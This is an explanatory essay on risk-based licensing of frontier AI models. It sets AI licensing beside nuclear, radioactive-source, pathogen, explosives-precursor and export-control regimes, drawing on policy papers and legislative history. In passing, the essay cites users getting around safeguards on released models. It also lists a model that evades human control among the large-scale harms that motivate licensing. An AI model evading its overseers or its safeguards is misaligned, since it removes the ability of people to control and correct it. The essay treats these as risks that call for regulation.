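# Risk-Based Licensing of AI and the Comparison with Other Dual-Use Technologies

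## What a licence is and why people want one for AI

Risk-based licensing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed form of regulation in which developers would need government permission to train or release the most capable AI models, while most other AI work would need none. Supporters usually point out that governments already require companies to get an agency's approval before running a nuclear reactor or selling a new drug, and argue that some AI models are, or will become, dangerous enough to be treated the same way. The idea became prominent in American politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license advanced AI systems. Congress has not created such an agency.

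The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary today. A developer can keep a frontier model on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish it as an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public.

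### The parts of a licence

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. It comes with conditions, and the authority that issued it can revoke it.

Licensing regimes authorise an activity that is "otherwise legally prohibited", according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article on the main proposals for regulating AI. The law first prohibits the activity, then sets conditions for permitting it. An authority decides whether an applicant meets those conditions and can later suspend or revoke the licence. The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how federal agencies work, defines "licensing" to include granting, renewing, denying, suspending and revoking a licence, as well as attaching conditions to it. At the Altman hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham backed "an agency that issues a license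 and can take it away."

In the United States, for example, nobody may sell a new vaccine without a licence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Guha and colleagues, the maker submits a draft label and extensive information on the product, its manufacture and the laboratory and clinical studies, and the agency then reviews the file and sometimes inspects the manufacturer. Other licences leave far more to official judgment. The US Treasury, for instance, decides case by case whether to allow a transaction that its sanctions would otherwise block.

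The FDA uses a stricter type of system, approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. This describes drug trials exactly but driving tests only loosely. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Most of the cost comes from these tests rather than the final decision. A firm with other products in development also has a reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator. Approval regulation works only under certain conditions, such as when the regulator can identify the product and measure its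 risks.

Revoking a licence may not stop people from using an AI model, a problem peculiar to AI. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the regulator can order the company to switch it off. But once a developer has released the weights, other people have copies that an order to the developer cannot recall. A regulator's control over an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the decision made before release.

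### One release under different rules

Several other kinds of rule resemble licensing, and politicians often mix them up. Suppose a company wants to sell access next month to a newly finished model that writes excellent software. In the company's own tests, the model also gave real help with planning a cyberattack. What the company must do depends on the rule in force.

| Rule | What the company has to do | Can an authority hold up the release? |
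|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about the model, such as its training data, limits and test results | No |
| Registration | File information about the model with a regulator | Only until the company has filed |
| Certification | Choose, if it wishes, to have its practices checked against a recognised standard | No; it can release without the certificate |
| Audit | Let an outside examiner check the model against a law or standard | Only if another law makes release depend on the result |
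| Liability | Nothing in advance; pay compensation if a court later holds it responsible for harm | No |
| Licence | Apply, meet the conditions and wait for an answer | Yes |
| Approval regulation | Run the tests that the regulator requires, hand over the data and wait for an answer | Yes, on the strength of the data |

The accounts of disclosure, registration, licensing and audit follow *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023). A current example of disclosure is a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, which Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Under such a rule, our imagined company would have to reveal more but could still launch on its planned date.

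The safer test of whether a scheme is a licence is whether a company needs official approval before going ahead, whatever the scheme is called. Guha and colleagues treat registration as close to a formality that lets a government keep track of an activity, and licensing as requiring review and deliberation, but they concede that the line blurs. The US Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before approving a pesticide, so pesticide "registration" is in effect a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act also defines "license" to include registrations and certificates.

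Supporters of licensing care most about how it differs from liability. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, explains that they prefer licensing because, if the harm could be severe, a system that makes developers work safely from the start may be more suitable than one that applies only after the harm has happened. For example, a court can do little about an epidemic, even though it can make a company pay for a stolen database.

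### What "risk-based" and "dual-use" mean

A rule is risk-based if the burden it imposes rises with how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Under such a system, a clinic that adapts a small model to sort its letters would need no permission. The maker of a stronger model might have to publish test results. Only the most dangerous activities would need a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the paper that worked out the licensing idea in most detail, reserved licences for the "highest-risk AI activities", and then only where evidence suggests a possibility of large-scale harm and other forms of regulation look inadequate.

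There is some disagreement about whether risk depends only on how a model is used or also on the model itself. Many AI rules grade the use, so the same model is subject to more duties in law enforcement than in a video game. Anderljung and colleagues argued for grading the model as well, because a general-purpose model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and the people who exploit it may be criminals or hostile governments, who do not answer to any sector's regulator.

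"Dual-use" has two meanings, both described in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023). In export law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's 2021 regulation, quoted in *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024), expressly includes software and technology, as well as items that help in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In research ethics, the term refers to work with high benefits and high risks, such as an influenza study that could help prevent the next pandemic or help somebody start one. The comparison between AI and pathogens relies mainly on this second meaning, in which a dual-use technology has legitimate uses but can also be used to cause serious harm.

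A loose definition of dual use covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, an everyday tool that also accounts for at least half of knife crimes. They observe that it would still be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. Hähnel similarly worries that if potential for risk were enough to put an item on an official control list, knives and computers would qualify.

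The mere possibility of misuse cannot justify a licence, because a licence takes a freedom away from everybody, including the great majority who would do no harm with it. The danger has to be large enough to warrant that. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a stricter criterion, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. A knife does not meet this criterion, since one attacker with one knife can hurt only so many people, but a contagious and deadly virus does. Showing that the harm could really happen matters as much as its scale, and a story about how it might happen is not enough.

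### Where the proposal came from

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article "An FDA for Algorithms" proposed an agency that could review safety studies and approve algorithms before anyone deployed them. Few politicians took up the subject until 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced AI. Company heads rarely ask for their own products to be licensed, but Guha and colleagues noted in a 2023 brief that firms which support licensing may gain from it, since it can keep competitors out.

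Anderljung and colleagues published their paper later that year. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though not every author endorsed every claim. They began from three problems. First, dangerous abilities can emerge in a model unpredictably, and testers can miss them. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail, because users keep finding ways around them. Third, models spread. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars but running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

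The authors considered three ways to make developers follow safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, which the authors thought would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could impose binding standards and punish breaches with fines, public censure or exclusion from the market. Or the government could require a licence, and here they separated two kinds:

- A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a frontier model widely. The developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it.
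- A development licence would apply earlier, before or during training. It could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment ahead of each new training run.

The second is more intrusive, and the paper gave several reasons for considering it. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use unreleased models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be sold, because the developer means to use them to produce something else. The paper also cited precedents for controls at the research stage. American rules require a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

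The paper was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and warned that premature rules might become hard to change, hamper safety research and entrench the largest companies. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, later extended the scheme to a third stage, the data centre. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

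In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative outline, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. It calls for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A licence would depend on programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The outline lists liability and transparency separately, as additions to the licence. It uses "register" and "license" interchangeably and does not specify when the body could refuse. A bill from the same year, by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, would have licensed dominant technology platforms as companies, without a separate licence for each model.

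None of this became law. The entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted. Altman's message also changed. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). Hawley and Blumenthal continued their effort with a bill in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to take part in a government evaluation programme, and would fine a developer $1 million for each day it deployed a model without doing so (Nextgov, 2025, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*).

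The question of mandatory licensing was open again by the autumn of 2026, although a paper from the Hoover Institution notes that an executive order in June had said it should not be read as authorising such licensing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models. Such a power comes close to a licence. In the same month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also pressed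 Congress to act, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside his own company.

### The argument in five premises

The proposals differ in scope and detail, but the case for treating AI models like other dangerous dual-use technologies comes down to five premises.

1. **Some models could enable harm on a large scale.** This is what separates a model from a kitchen knife. Anderljung and colleagues gave as examples a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack, and one that evades human control.
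2. **Licensing has worked for other technologies of which this is true.** It is not enough that governments license reactors and pathogens. The licences must have reduced the danger, at a cost that was worth paying.
3. **AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made licensing work.** Equal danger would not be sufficient. If nuclear licensing succeeds because the material is scarce and hard to make, for example, then scarcity is the respect that counts.
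4. **A threshold can separate the models that need a licence from the rest.** Without one, the rule either misses dangerous models or burdens harmless ones, and in the second case it is no longer risk-based.
5. **Control over models would substantially limit the harm.** An attacker may need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model, and may have other sources of information. The premise is that holding back the model would still make a large difference.

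The second and third premises together form an argument from analogy. A supporter could defend AI licensing without the analogy, but would then have to show on other grounds that an untried system would work. The first and fifth premises are easy to confuse, but the first can be true when the fifth is false. A model might give an attacker real help, yet licensing models might do little to stop the attack, because the attacker could get equivalent help elsewhere or would have failed anyway.

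Even if all five hold, it follows only that licensing would do some good. Calling it the right model also means claiming that it would do better than the alternatives once the drawbacks are counted. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation coexists in many fields with liability, self-regulation and other tools, and that a good case for one does not by itself defeat the case for another. The company with the capable but dangerous coding model might face an audit, a duty to report incidents and the threat of lawsuits all at once. A supporter of licensing has to show what the power to forbid the model's release would add to these measures.

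## How other dangerous dual-use technologies are licensed

The second premise is that licensing has worked for other technologies that could do harm on a large scale. Supporters of AI licensing most often cite nuclear power and dangerous pathogens. Two other regimes are also relevant because they cover ordinary goods that have a dangerous use: export controls and the European Union's rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives. The same questions apply to each regime: what needs a licence, what triggers the duty to have one, what an applicant must show, who enforces the rules, and where the regime has failed.

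### Nuclear reactors

An American power company normally needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) twice, once to build a reactor and again to run it. The federal rule *License required; limited work authorization*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), forbids anyone to make, own or use a reactor without a licence, or to begin construction without a permit. A company may clear the land, dig the pit and put up fences and offices before it has the permit, because the rule doesn't count these as construction, but it may not drive piles or pour foundations for anything the plant's safety depends on.

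A company that wants to start early can ask for a limited authorisation to lay foundations. The NRC must first find that the applicant is technically qualified and that there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety". The company builds at its own risk. If opponents later contest the full permit at a hearing, the presiding officer must not consider the money already spent. This rule prevents a company from making refusal awkward by building quickly.

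Under the eCFR's *Standards for construction permits, operating licenses, and combined licenses*, a company that applies for an operating licence first receives a construction permit if its application meets the standards. Under a newer eCFR rule, *Issuance of operating licenses*, it gets the operating licence after it has built the plant and carried out any necessary safety tests. A company can instead apply for one combined licence. The two-stage process is close to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because evidence from one stage decides whether the company may go on to the next.

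The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was licensed, and so were its operators. Recent complaints about reactor licensing have been more about delay and cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reform itself, and in July 2026 it proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called the rewrite possibly the most consequential in a generation. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the aims include dropping outdated requirements and giving applicants more flexibility, and the changes would cover existing plants as well as new ones. A separate final NRC rule lets applicants rely on authorisations that the Energy or War Department has already given to a demonstration reactor of the same design. The government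 is therefore revising the best-known precedent for AI licensing, largely because it thinks the rules have been too burdensome.

### Radioactive material

The NRC also licenses the radioactive sources used to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and find flaws in welds. An attacker could use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material from one of these sources in a "dirty bomb", though none of them can cause a nuclear explosion. In 39 states, a state agency does most of this licensing under an agreement with the NRC.

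The rules for radioactive material depend on quantity. The Government Accountability Office's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes five categories based on D, the smallest amount of a given substance that could permanently injure someone who handled it. Category 1 covers amounts above 1,000D, category 2 covers 10D to 1,000D, and category 3 covers D to 10D. Amounts in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

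Every buyer of a category 3 radioactive source needs a licence, but the seller can accept a copy of it. The checks are much stricter for the higher-risk categories 1 and 2. The seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an NRC database, then report the sale to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day. Holders must also run background checks on staff and protect the material in use and in transit, under a rule that the NRC (2013) adopted because of fears raised by the attacks of 11 September 2001.

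GAO investigators have tried three times to exploit this system by posing as customers. *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (PBS News Hour, 2007) reports that in the 2007 test they got a genuine licence using only a post office box, a phone number and a fax machine. They then altered the licence and persuaded sellers to promise them a dangerous quantity. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test, in which they invented three companies and leased vacant premises for each. The controls stopped two, but the third obtained a licence. The investigators altered that licence as well and arranged enough category 3 orders to make a category 2 quantity.

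On their third attempt, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. They sent copies to two American vendors, which accepted payment and shipped category 3 sources. The investigators refused the parcels on delivery, but a real attacker could have kept both and might have continued ordering from other vendors until the sources added up to category 2. One foreign vendor caught the forgery and contacted the state regulator, which called in the FBI. No American rule required the vendor to check the licence, and checking was against its financial interest.

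GAO asked the NRC to require that check from all category 3 sellers immediately. NRC officials said they had the power to order it but did not see a sufficient basis for doing so, and planned only to continue a slower rulemaking begun in December 2021. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", and the rulemaking ended with a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The commission had also split two to two in 2009 over whether to track category 3 sources nationally. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in March 2026. The following month, the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposed revising the security rules for categories 1 and 2.

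The NRC and GAO disagree about which harms to count, and where a risk-based threshold belongs depends a good deal on that choice. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it judges a dirty bomb mainly by prompt deaths and the direct health effects of radiation. Few people would die from these effects, even with quantities well above category 3. GAO also counts the consequences of evacuation and contamination, which it expects to include hundreds of deaths and billions of dollars in losses. It points to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, in which about one curie of caesium, less than a category 3 quantity, led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs.

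Better checks on buyers would also do nothing about people who already have access. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace. According to a court filing, he meant to release the radioactive material at a nearby mall.

### Pathogens and toxins

The American rules on pathogens grew out of two incidents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required laboratories to register if they sent or received certain dangerous agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists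 and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2002 Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register with the program before it may hold a listed agent, so registration works as a licence. Each registration covers particular agents, places and people. Applicants must have plans for security, safety and emergencies, and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access for legal bars, such as serious criminal convictions and suspected links to terrorism. The registration and each person's access approval last at most three years. The agencies must approve each transfer in advance, and some experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval. Since 2012,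 laboratories have also had to assess the suitability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to keep assessing them after hiring.

A principal investigator can hold a small quantity of a toxin without registering, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin. Anyone who transfers such an amount must first document that the recipient has a legitimate need for it. Living bacteria and viruses have no such allowance, because a small sample can be grown into a large one, but regulators can exempt weakened strains.

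The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. As an important part of that case, investigators had matched a few unusual genetic variants among the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011. It found the match consistent with that origin but less conclusive than the department had suggested, and said that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticised the validation and statistics behind the genetic tests. Neither body was trying to decide whether Ivins was guilty.

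If the department was right, the attacker was a specialist with legitimate professional reasons to work with anthrax, and a licensing system would have given him access. The suitability checks introduced in 2012 are meant to address this weakness, but no one knows whether they would have caught him.

Licensed laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department found that an army facility in Utah had for years shipped supposedly inactivated anthrax that contained live spores. A year earlier, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room near Washington. Some attackers don't use a registered laboratory at all, and the ricin in letters sent to President Obama in 2013 came from castor beans.

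### Chemicals for home-made explosives

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) regulates substances that millions of people buy for harmless reasons, mainly by concentration. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is a bleach and disinfectant that terrorists have also used to make explosives. As adopted, the regulation lets anyone buy it at up to 12 per cent by weight. Between 12 and 35 per cent, a member state may allow sales to private buyers who hold a licence. Above 35 per cent, no private buyer can have it. Nine substances have concentration limits, but for five of them, including ammonium nitrate, private buyers cannot get a licence to go above the limit. Nine more, including acetone, remain on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

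Officials assessing a licence application must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker solution or another product would do, the storage plans, and the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. They must refuse the licence if they have reasonable doubts about the purpose. A licence lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. At each sale, the shop checks the buyer's identity and licence and writes the amount on the licence, which makes it harder to stockpile the chemical through many small purchases. American sellers of category 3 radioactive sources have no equivalent duty.

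Businesses and farmers do not need a licence, but they must show identification, give details of their trade and state what the chemical is for. The seller judges whether the stated use is plausible. Sellers must keep these records for 18 months and report a transaction within 24 hours of judging it suspicious. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain the intended use or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Enforcement therefore depends largely on shop staff, and a buyer with a real company and a believable story could probably pass their checks.

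EU member states differ in how they regulate private buyers' access to chemicals that can be used to make explosives. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 countries that prohibit access and eight that have some form of licensing, including Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. Portugal licenses only one substance.

The same page lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, two in France, two in Britain and one in Belgium. All five happened under an earlier, weaker EU regulation, so they are evidence against that regulation rather than the current rules, which have applied since February 2021.

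Attackers can also switch to unlisted chemicals. The Commission can change the concentration limits by a fairly quick procedure, but it cannot use it to add a substance to the restricted list. A member state can immediately restrict an unlisted substance on its own territory if it has reasonable grounds, and the Commission then has 60 days to overrule the decision. A revision of the whole regulation is in preparation, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a Norwegian page that follows EU legislation.

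### Exports of goods, software and knowledge

Export controls apply to transfers, so a company may make a machine and sell it at home without any permission, yet need a licence to send it abroad. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two ways a licence requirement can arise. One is a control list, which identifies goods, software and technology by their technical specifications. The other is a "catch-all" control, which covers unlisted items because of how they will be used, such as to build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

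The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains that the catch-all in the United States depends on what the exporter knows. No one may export an American item of any kind without a licence if they know it will help to make such a weapon or a missile. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability that it will, or if they avoid finding out. If something about a customer looks odd, the exporter must clear it up before shipping. The Commerce Department can also tell a company, orally or in writing, that a particular transaction needs a licence, even though no published list covers it. This lets officials act quickly on intelligence that the seller could not have had, but it also means that a company cannot always tell from the rules in advance whether it will need a licence.

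Some American controls apply to the person rather than the item. An American who helps anyone develop a biological weapon breaks the law even if all the software and information involved are foreign or public. CSET acknowledges that the controls miss activity that takes place wholly inside the United States without foreigners, foreigners abroad who use foreign products, and anyone who has no reason to suspect a weapons use and has heard nothing from the department.

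Knowledge is the hardest thing to control. The international definition of "technology" covers the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and such information can cross a border in an email or a conversation, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on investigations and digital forensics, and that some researchers and companies do not realise they are exporters. Most systems exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, partly because controlling either would do a lot of damage for little gain.

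A Norwegian case shows how much can depend on those exemptions. In late 2018 and early 2019, a German-Iranian professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology let four Iranian doctoral students use a scanning electron microscope. Such microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s, and the rector of the University of Oslo compared them to a laboratory's knife and fork. They are on the dual-use list because they can be used to study alloys for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The professor had no licence, and a district court sentenced him to eight months in prison, after taking off four months for his department's "deficient routines", as reported in Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope*.

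An appeal court acquitted him, according to Håvard Rustad Markussen's 2025 essay *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The court found that he had never needed a licence, because the work was basic research and knowledge of how to use the microscope was already public. By then the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career. The university began routing hiring and guest visits through its head of security. A biomedical researcher in Bergen said a colleague had waited nearly a year for a licence to employ a Chinese scientist, and admitted that it was tempting to choose a weaker candidate who could start sooner. One Norwegian research centre stopped hiring from Iran, China and Russia.

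Markussen argues that officials should ask at the start whether research is basic and whether its results are already public. These questions now come up mainly as a defence, after someone has been accused. One prosecution cannot show how export controls work in general, and Markussen accepts that technology for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons needs control. But the point about timing is a good one, because an exemption gives researchers little freedom if they can be sure of it only after an appeal.

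International export controls are weakening as well. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country agreement behind many national control lists, makes decisions by consensus, and Russia, a member, often blocks them. China has never joined.

### Faulty products and dangerous users

| Regime | What needs a licence | What triggers the duty | What the applicant must show | Who enforces it | Where it has failed |
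|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors (US) | Building and running a plant | Any reactor, from the first safety-related foundations | A safe design and technical competence | The NRC, through reviews and inspections | Three Mile Island; slow and costly reviews |
| Radioactive material (US) | Holding a source | Type and quantity, with much stricter checks from category 2 | A genuine organisation with a legitimate use | The NRC, state agencies and sellers | Altered and forged licences; theft by an employee |
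| Select agents (US) | A laboratory, its staff and each transfer | Any dangerous live strain on the list; toxins above a set amount | Vetted staff; security and safety plans | Two federal agencies, with FBI checks | The 2001 letters, if the Justice Department was right; live anthrax sent by mistake |
| Explosives precursors (EU) | Purchase and possession by a private person | Concentration above a limit | A real need, a suitable background and safe storage | National authorities and shops | Bombings under the earlier regulation |
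| Export controls | A transfer abroad | A listed specification, or a suspect use or user | Who will use the item, and for what | Exporters, customs and prosecutors | Transfers that nobody can see; an overturned conviction in Norway |

One of the two purposes of these licences is to protect people from a product that goes wrong. This is the main purpose of reactor licences and new drug approvals. The applicant also wants to avoid accidents, and the regulator can learn a great deal by examining the product because reactors and drugs cannot deliberately conceal their defects.

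Explosives rules and export controls address the opposite risk, that a working product reaches the wrong person. Testing the product does little to reveal this risk, because a bomb-maker can use acid that passes every purity test. Regulators instead need to know who the buyer is, what the material is for, and whether the buyer's account is credible. Some applicants will lie, as GAO's investigators did, and will look for the seller that checks least. Radioactive sources and pathogens need both kinds of protection, because careless and malicious users can both do serious harm.

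People who say that AI should be licensed "like reactors and pathogens" are conflating licences that check whether a technology is safe with licences that control who can use it. The deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed follows the pattern of drug approval, yet several of the harms they feared most come from people misusing a working model. Tests can show what a model would let such people do, but not who will use it, which is what a licence against misuse is meant to control.

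### Whether the licences have reduced harm

Measuring what a licence achieves requires comparing the world with the licence to the same world without it, which is close to impossible for rare attacks. For example, nobody has set off a dirty bomb in the United States, but that does not show that the licensing system prevented one. Suppose that attacks happened independently at a steady average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in 25 years would be e^(−25λ), which stays above 5 per cent as long as λ is below about 0.12. The absence of attacks since 2001 is therefore consistent with a rate as high as one every eight years. It is equally consistent with a rate close to zero, in which case the licences may have had almost nothing to prevent.

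Reactors offer somewhat better evidence, because regulators can track faults and unplanned shutdowns at plants over time. But the NRC can't take all the credit for reactor safety, because the power companies set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and every owner stands to lose billions of dollars in a meltdown.

The most useful evidence on misuse licences probably comes from tests of the controls. In GAO's 2016 exercise, the licensing offices stopped two of the three fake companies. In 2022, a single enquiry to the regulator exposed a forged licence, while the two sellers who relied on a paper copy did not notice the forgery. The investigators did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material, because sellers would have had to verify the licence. This suggests that checks on each sale stop some impostors. However, three exercises are a small sample, and an attacker who failed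 to get a radioactive source might choose another weapon.

Some European countries have bans and others issue licences, but bombings are too few, and the threat varies too much between countries, for a comparison to show much about which approach works better. The 2019 regulation requires governments to report each year how many suspicious transactions, thefts and licence applications they have recorded. These figures measure how busy the system is, and a rise in reports could mean either that more people are trying to make bombs or that shops have become more alert. The Commission was due to evaluate the regulation by February 2026 and was still working on the evaluation in November 2025.

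Export controls are under review too. In June, the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of its dual-use regulation. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, the evaluation will also examine whether the rules have minimised unnecessary burdens on trade and promoted research collaboration. The drawbacks of export controls are easier to see than the benefits, because a university's records hold some trace of a researcher who was never hired, while the public usually sees no evidence of a weapons programme that failed for lack of a part.

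A modest version of the second premise therefore holds. Licences have made dangerous materials harder to get for outsiders without credentials, at least where somebody checks each transfer. There is much less reason to think that licences stop trusted insiders or people who can make the material themselves. Nobody knows how many attacks licences have prevented.

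## Whether AI is enough like the things that are licensed

The third premise is that AI resembles licensed technologies in the respects that made licensing work. Nuclear and pathogen licences rely on officials being able to find, count and lock up a physical thing. Supporters of AI licensing often compare it to drug approval instead, because the FDA's main job is to find out what a new product does before the public gets it. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that drug approval depends on, and frontier AI can be checked against each of them.

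### How a drug reaches the market

A drug company first tests a promising molecule on animals to learn about dosing and toxicity. Before giving it to people, the company files an application, which the FDA has up to 30 days to review. Phase I trials then look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, and each phase can take between a few months and four years. The company then applies for approval. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, FDA experts spend six to ten months deciding.

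After approval, the FDA can demand further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. Firms are less diligent once they have the approval they wanted. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

This system took most of a century to build. A 1906 law let the government remove bad medicines from sale but not block new ones before they went on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic that it had checked for flavour and appearance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required evidence of safety, and in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, it also required evidence of effectiveness.

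### The conditions for drug approval

**An identifiable product.** The FDA approves a particular molecule. Every patient takes the same substance, so the agency can combine results from thousands of people. In one sense an AI model is even easier to identify, because its weights are a computer file. A regulator could record a digital fingerprint of that file, which would change if anyone altered a single weight.

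However, small changes to a model can greatly change its risk. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or connect it to software that gives it tools and lets it attempt a task many times. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a model has become a new product that needs its own approval. Companies also now sell more than the model itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the published scores of two leading products, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks. A regulator could approve the whole system, but would then have to decide which of the company's frequent updates require new tests.

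**Identifiable firms.** A regulator could easily find the companies that train Claude, GPT or Gemini. It would find it much harder to identify the businesses that adapt these models and build them into other products, and it could not find everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Drugs reach patients mainly through doctors and pharmacists, who have professional duties and can be sued for negligence, but AI has no equivalent profession between the maker and the user.

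Frontier developers also have little experience with close supervision. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with American banks, which report hundreds or thousands of figures to regulators every quarter. In 2022 government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners.

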